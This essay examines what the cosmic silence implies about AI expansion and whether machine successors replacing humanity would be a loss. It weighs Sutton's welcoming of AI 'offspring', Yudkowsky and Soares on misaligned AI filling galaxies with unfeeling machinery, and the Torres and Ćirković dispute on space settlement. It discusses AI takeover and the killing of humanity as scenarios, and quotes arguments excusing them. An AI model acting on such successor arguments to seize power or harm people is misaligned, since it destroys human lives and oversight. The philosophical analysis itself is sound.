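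Suppose someone begins by giving equal odds to two views: that half of all civilisations lead to visible expansion, and that almost none do. Suppose also that our galaxy has had either no other civilisations or thousands of them. If it has had thousands and expansion is common, the silence is nearly impossible. If e is the chance that nobody else has arisen, the silence lowers the chance that expansion is common from 50 percent to

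e / (1 + e)

| Chance that nobody else has arisen in the galaxy | Chance that expansion is common, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |

The middle row uses a result that De Visscher reports from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. These three randomly combined published estimates for the Drake equation, and in about 30 percent of the combinations, we were the only civilization in the galaxy. The last row uses De Visscher's case in which life rarely begins. For someone who finds that case plausible, the silence is almost no evidence about what AIs do.

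The selection effect could make these reductions smaller, because nobody could have observed a galaxy that machines had already filled. How much smaller depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which philosophers dispute.

The rarity of intelligent life would explain the silence just as well as the rarity of expansion, because either would leave the sky looking empty. Life on Earth began within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, which may mean that life starts easily, but intelligence took billions of years longer and may be hard to evolve. We can't settle either point from one planet, particularly since we could only have evolved on a planet where every step succeeded.

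We also can't infer from the silence whether AI kills its makers, because a planet where an AI did so and never left would look the same from Earth as a planet that never had life. The silence isn't evidence against misaligned AI in particular, since a friendly AI that filled the galaxy with happy people would leave visible traces too.

In 2008 Bostrom wrote that he hoped searches for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. Finding complex life that had arisen independently on another planet would suggest that such life is common, and that the obstacle that keeps the sky empty is more likely to lie between intelligence and expansion into space. It would then be less likely that an AI from Earth will spread across the galaxy, and more likely that something, possibly AI itself, stops civilisations like ours first.

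## Would a universe of machines without biological life be a loss?

An astronomer could measure the waste heat of a galaxy full of Dyson swarms, but could not tell whether anyone there was happy. People who accept every step of the argument still disagree about how bad a universe of machines without biological life would be, and some well-known AI researchers think it could be good. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three losses as one: the killing of people and other creatures alive now, the end of biological life, and the loss of a future that would have been worth having.

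### Three losses

These losses can come apart, as four possible outcomes for the Earth and the reachable universe show.

| What happens | Killing of those alive now | End of Earth's biological life | Loss of a valuable future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling machines destroy life on Earth and fill the galaxies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious, happy machines do the same | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Living things die out peacefully and conscious, happy machines carry on | No | Yes | Mostly not |
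| AI spares the Earth and fills everywhere else with unfeeling machinery | No | No | Mostly yes |

A conscious and happy machine civilisation would therefore make up for most of the third loss, but for neither of the others. Someone who cares only about total happiness might reply that only the third loss matters. A single Dyson swarm could run vastly more emulated people than are alive today, so eight billion deaths would barely change the total. Many people reject this reasoning because killing people deprives them of their lives, whereas never creating a mind deprives no one.

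*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tests the idea that killing humanity would be justified if a superior successor replaced it. In its example, an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own, but nearly everyone would still want humanity to fight back. Similarly, no one would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The essay concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than who is more advanced. The example is a good argument against replacement by force, but it doesn't show that a peaceful replacement would be wrong.

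*How to prevent the coming inhuman future* would count the end of biological humans as a loss even if everyone chose, over thousands of years, to become digital or to have no children. It treats keeping the future recognisably human as a basic moral principle, because we become less able to judge future minds as they grow less like us. Murder, for instance, might mean nothing to a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. This is a good reason to be unsure whether such a future would be good, but not to conclude that it would be bad. The principle also gives no reason to preserve other species. A better reason to regret their end is that evolution took about four billion years to produce them and would not produce the same ones again.

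### The case for successors

Moravec welcomed the prospect of machine descendants, and the most prominent defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he gave four reasons why AI, or people augmented by it, will inevitably succeed us:

- No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
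- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton thus agrees with people who fear an AI takeover about many of the facts, but he thinks we should feel differently about those facts. In his view, the universe has produced stars, then planets, then life, and is now producing designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers who understand a mind can improve it much faster. He says we can choose to regard AIs as "our offspring" and be proud of what they achieve. In *The future of AI* (2026), a lecture at UCLA, he called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He has also imagined that AIs had killed everyone and asked, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent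 life".

Sutton also argues that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* Google's co-founder Larry Page made a related charge in 2015, when he called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. The charge is strong if the machines think and feel as we do, since it is hard to see why it should matter what a mind is made of. The economist Robin Hanson, co-author of the grabby aliens model, partly agrees. He has argued that our biological descendants would also come to hold values we would find strange, so much of the fear of AI is a fear of long-term change.

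None of this shows that every successor would be worth having. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that a Russian tired of the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Sutton agreed that some outcomes would be worse than others, and that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". That condition rules out an AI takeover, and it fits badly with his unconcerned response to the idea of AIs killing everyone.

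Sutton's argument from design also fits today's AI poorly. Developers train a neural network until it performs well but understand only a small part of what it has learned. In that respect, they are more like parents who have a child without knowing how a brain works than like the designers he describes.

Page reportedly expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one won. But winning would only show that a mind is good at gaining resources, so even a paperclip maximiser could win.

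### Galaxies with nobody in them

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge of prejudice and say they care about minds of any kind, including minds that run on transistors and want very different things from us. They would be horrified if people built machines that could feel and then enslaved them, and they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They oppose building it soon because they expect that to lead to a future without consciousness, care or joy.

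*Losing the Future* imagines a region ten thousand light years in radius where machines harvest every star's energy and "nobody and nothing is happy about this". Deep Blue chose its chess moves by estimating its chances of winning, and a capacity for pleasure and pain would not have made it more efficient. The paper guesses that superintelligences won't need consciousness either. Engineers have found ways to build AI without copying a human brain neuron by neuron, which some people in the 2000s and 2010s insisted was the only realistic approach. If consciousness is just one way of doing a job, it will probably be common in the distant future only if someone with power wants it to be. An AI that started out conscious might even remove its own consciousness to save resources.

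Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the chance a superintelligence would care about consciousness is significantly less than 50 percent, and that the chance it would care about happy experiences is even lower.

An AI might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all feeling the same maximum pleasure forever. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even this happy future a tragedy compared with one full of varied lives. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) considers the idea that a future's value is the product of several factors. With ten factors, each at 80 percent of its best level, the future would have only about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰) of the value it could have had. If any factor were zero, the total would be zero too.

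In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an economy in which competition gradually removes whatever doesn't raise output, possibly including consciousness. The result could be a very rich and inventive society with "nobody there to benefit", which he called a "Disneyland without children". This could happen even if no single AI took over and all the machines began as emulations of happy people.

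Complexity alone would not make a universe of machines valuable. In a story by Soares, an AI burns all life on Earth for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets' speeches are all different, but there is no audience, and the AI feels nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who want a glorious machine civilisation have as much reason to delay superintelligence as people who want to stay alive. Ord's figures support this, since a century's delay would lose only about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies. If building superintelligence now gave a 20 percent chance of a happy machine civilisation, it would be worth waiting a century to raise that chance by even a millionth of a percentage point. This calculation leaves out the risk that some other disaster ends humanity during the wait, which probably matters more than the lost galaxies. Sutton would also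 deny that humanity can wait, because he thinks nobody can stop the research.

### How Soares ranks the outcomes

Soares has ranked four ways the future could go, using what he admits are rough and unstable guesses.

| Who shapes the reachable universe, from best to worst | What Soares expects |
|---|---|
| People, with the help of superintelligent AI that shares their aims | A future far better than people could create alone |
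| People who never build superintelligence, if no aliens overpower them | An 82 percent chance of a future at least as good as galaxies full of flourishing human lives |
| A randomly chosen alien species | Usually something between fairly good and neutral |
| A misaligned AI | Mostly machinery that feels nothing |

He thinks each step down the list loses a large part of the value. He is more pessimistic about the second outcome than the table suggests, because he sees an 80 percent chance that aliens or their AI would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence.

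Soares and Sutton both hope for a universe of strange new minds, so they agree more about the top of the list than their dispute suggests. They disagree about whether building superintelligence with today's methods is likely to produce such minds. Anyone who welcomes whatever intelligence wins the competition would rank misaligned AI near the top. Under the principle in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the second outcome might be the best.

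The most doubtful part of the ranking is that it places aliens above misaligned AI. Soares reasons that evolution would have shaped aliens in some of the ways it shaped us, such as making them live in groups and raise young, while training shapes an AI very differently. But language models, unlike aliens, learn from human writing. If some of what that writing expresses survives in a superintelligence's goals, its future could contain more that we would value than an alien's would. The same uncertainty underlies Soares and Christiano's disagreement over whether an AI would spare us.

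Soares also doesn't think that value depends on consciousness alone. He guesses that many alien species feel nothing, but suspects that people would prefer a universe containing such a species, with its own history and culture, to an empty one. If so, a machine civilisation could have some value even if nobody in it was conscious, provided its culture amounted to more than puppet shows.

### Should anyone settle space?

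Bostrom and Soares think a future spread across many galaxies could be enormously good. The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that it would more likely be terrible, even without misaligned AI. Settlers on distant worlds would evolve, or redesign themselves, into many species with their own religions, politics and ways of thinking. They would struggle to understand one another and would have extremely powerful weapons, and no government could keep the peace across such distances.

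The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people without a common power over them live in a state of war, because even those who want peace have reason to strike first. Torres expects the same in space. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the conclusion that every second of delay in settling space "should be seen as immensely desirable", whereas Bostrom had counted each second as an enormous loss of possible lives. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres added that settling space could make human annihilation more likely, the opposite of the usual argument for settling Mars. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* also predicts that settlement would multiply suffering, partly because people might take wild animals to other planets.

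In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018) replied to Torres on several points, including weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, which means converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy. Even then, the stars would take tens of millions of years to disperse.

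He also argues that wars between stars would make little sense. An invading fleet would take years or centuries to arrive, the defenders could destroy whatever it came for, and billions of other stars would be undefended. Religious wars would also be rare, because sending ideas by radio is easier than sending armies.

This is a good answer to the idea that settlers would fight over resources while plenty of stars were still free, but it is less convincing about fear, which was Hobbes's reason for striking first. An attacker who only wants to remove a threat doesn't need to bring anything home. A one-tonne object at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3,300 megatons of TNT, more than 60 times the largest bomb ever tested. Settlers could protect themselves by spreading over many small habitats, but they couldn't move a planet out of the way.

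Ćirković expects minds that no longer depend on biology to leave aggression behind, since natural selection produced it. That may be true of uploads who live comfortably and can copy themselves at will. But Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that AIs with open-ended goals would come into conflict over resources, and their argument doesn't assume inherited aggression. Ćirković adds that a "spaceship maximizer" would outcompete a paperclip maximiser, so absurd goals would die out. But a competent paperclip maximiser would also build spaceships first. Even if the spaceship maximizer won, a universe full of spaceships with nobody aboard would be no better than one full of paperclips.

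Ćirković's strongest objection is that Torres's argument applies to Earth as well. If diversity leads to war, freedom on Earth is dangerous too, and more so because rivals here can easily reach each other. Ćirković finds it repugnant to suppress diversity for the sake of peace, and points out that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could answer that governments on Earth can enforce peace without making everyone alike, but that no government could do so across thousands of light years. This answer works only for very distant settlements. Messages cross the solar system in hours, so a colony on Mars could share a government with Earth.

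Staying on Earth is also dangerous. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits the Earth with a probability of about one in 100 million per year. Over the 1.1 billion years that the Earth may remain habitable for complex life, the chance of avoiding every such impact would be e⁻¹¹, or about one in 60,000. But people could deflect asteroids without settling other planets, and nobody has to decide now about the next billion years. Ćirković also warns that another species could fill the space we left empty and might cause more suffering than we would.

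A single superintelligence without rivals would change this dispute, because it would provide the common power that Torres thinks distant settlers would lack. There might then be no war, but the universe would be peaceful because it was empty. If copies of the superintelligence gradually developed different goals, they could end up in the situation Torres describes.

### If nobody knows whether machines can feel

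There is no agreed test for machine consciousness. Language models can describe feelings fluently, but they learned to do so from human writing, so their descriptions are poor evidence either way.

One argument for machine consciousness is that intelligent beings have probably arisen many times in the universe out of different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only those built like us were conscious. Soares replies that human consciousness may be an accident of our evolutionary history. To show that something can be powerful without being conscious, he imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe unless it ends up full of paperclips. From the outside, the machine would seem to plan brilliantly and defend itself, although it does not think. He is about 90 percent confident that if people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than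 1 percent would be conscious.

The time machine example shows only that powerful results don't logically require consciousness. Nobody can build such a machine, and a real AI must model the world and perhaps itself, which could be enough for consciousness. Soares's 90 percent estimate rests largely on his own unfinished theory of the mind.

Uncertainty about machine consciousness affects each position differently. The case for proudly handing over to our machine "offspring" loses most of its appeal if they feel nothing, unless one values intelligence for its own sake. For Yudkowsky and Soares, widespread machine consciousness would be good news only if the machines were also happy. Bostrom's empty society would have conscious members if every sufficiently complex mind were conscious. People who think the future should stay human can hold that view whether or not machines are conscious.

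People most worried about suffering could prefer a galaxy of unfeeling machines, which contains no pain, to a galaxy of conscious machines that might be miserable. If machines can feel, these people would see expansion as more dangerous, while Sutton would see it as more worthwhile.

Machine consciousness would also matter long before any machines left Earth. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews books that raise the possibility that near-future AI systems, singly or together, could have interests that outweigh human ones. People might then owe such systems a share of resources and some freedom, much as Sutton believes. But the machines would have no more right than the alien fleet to kill anyone for the rest.
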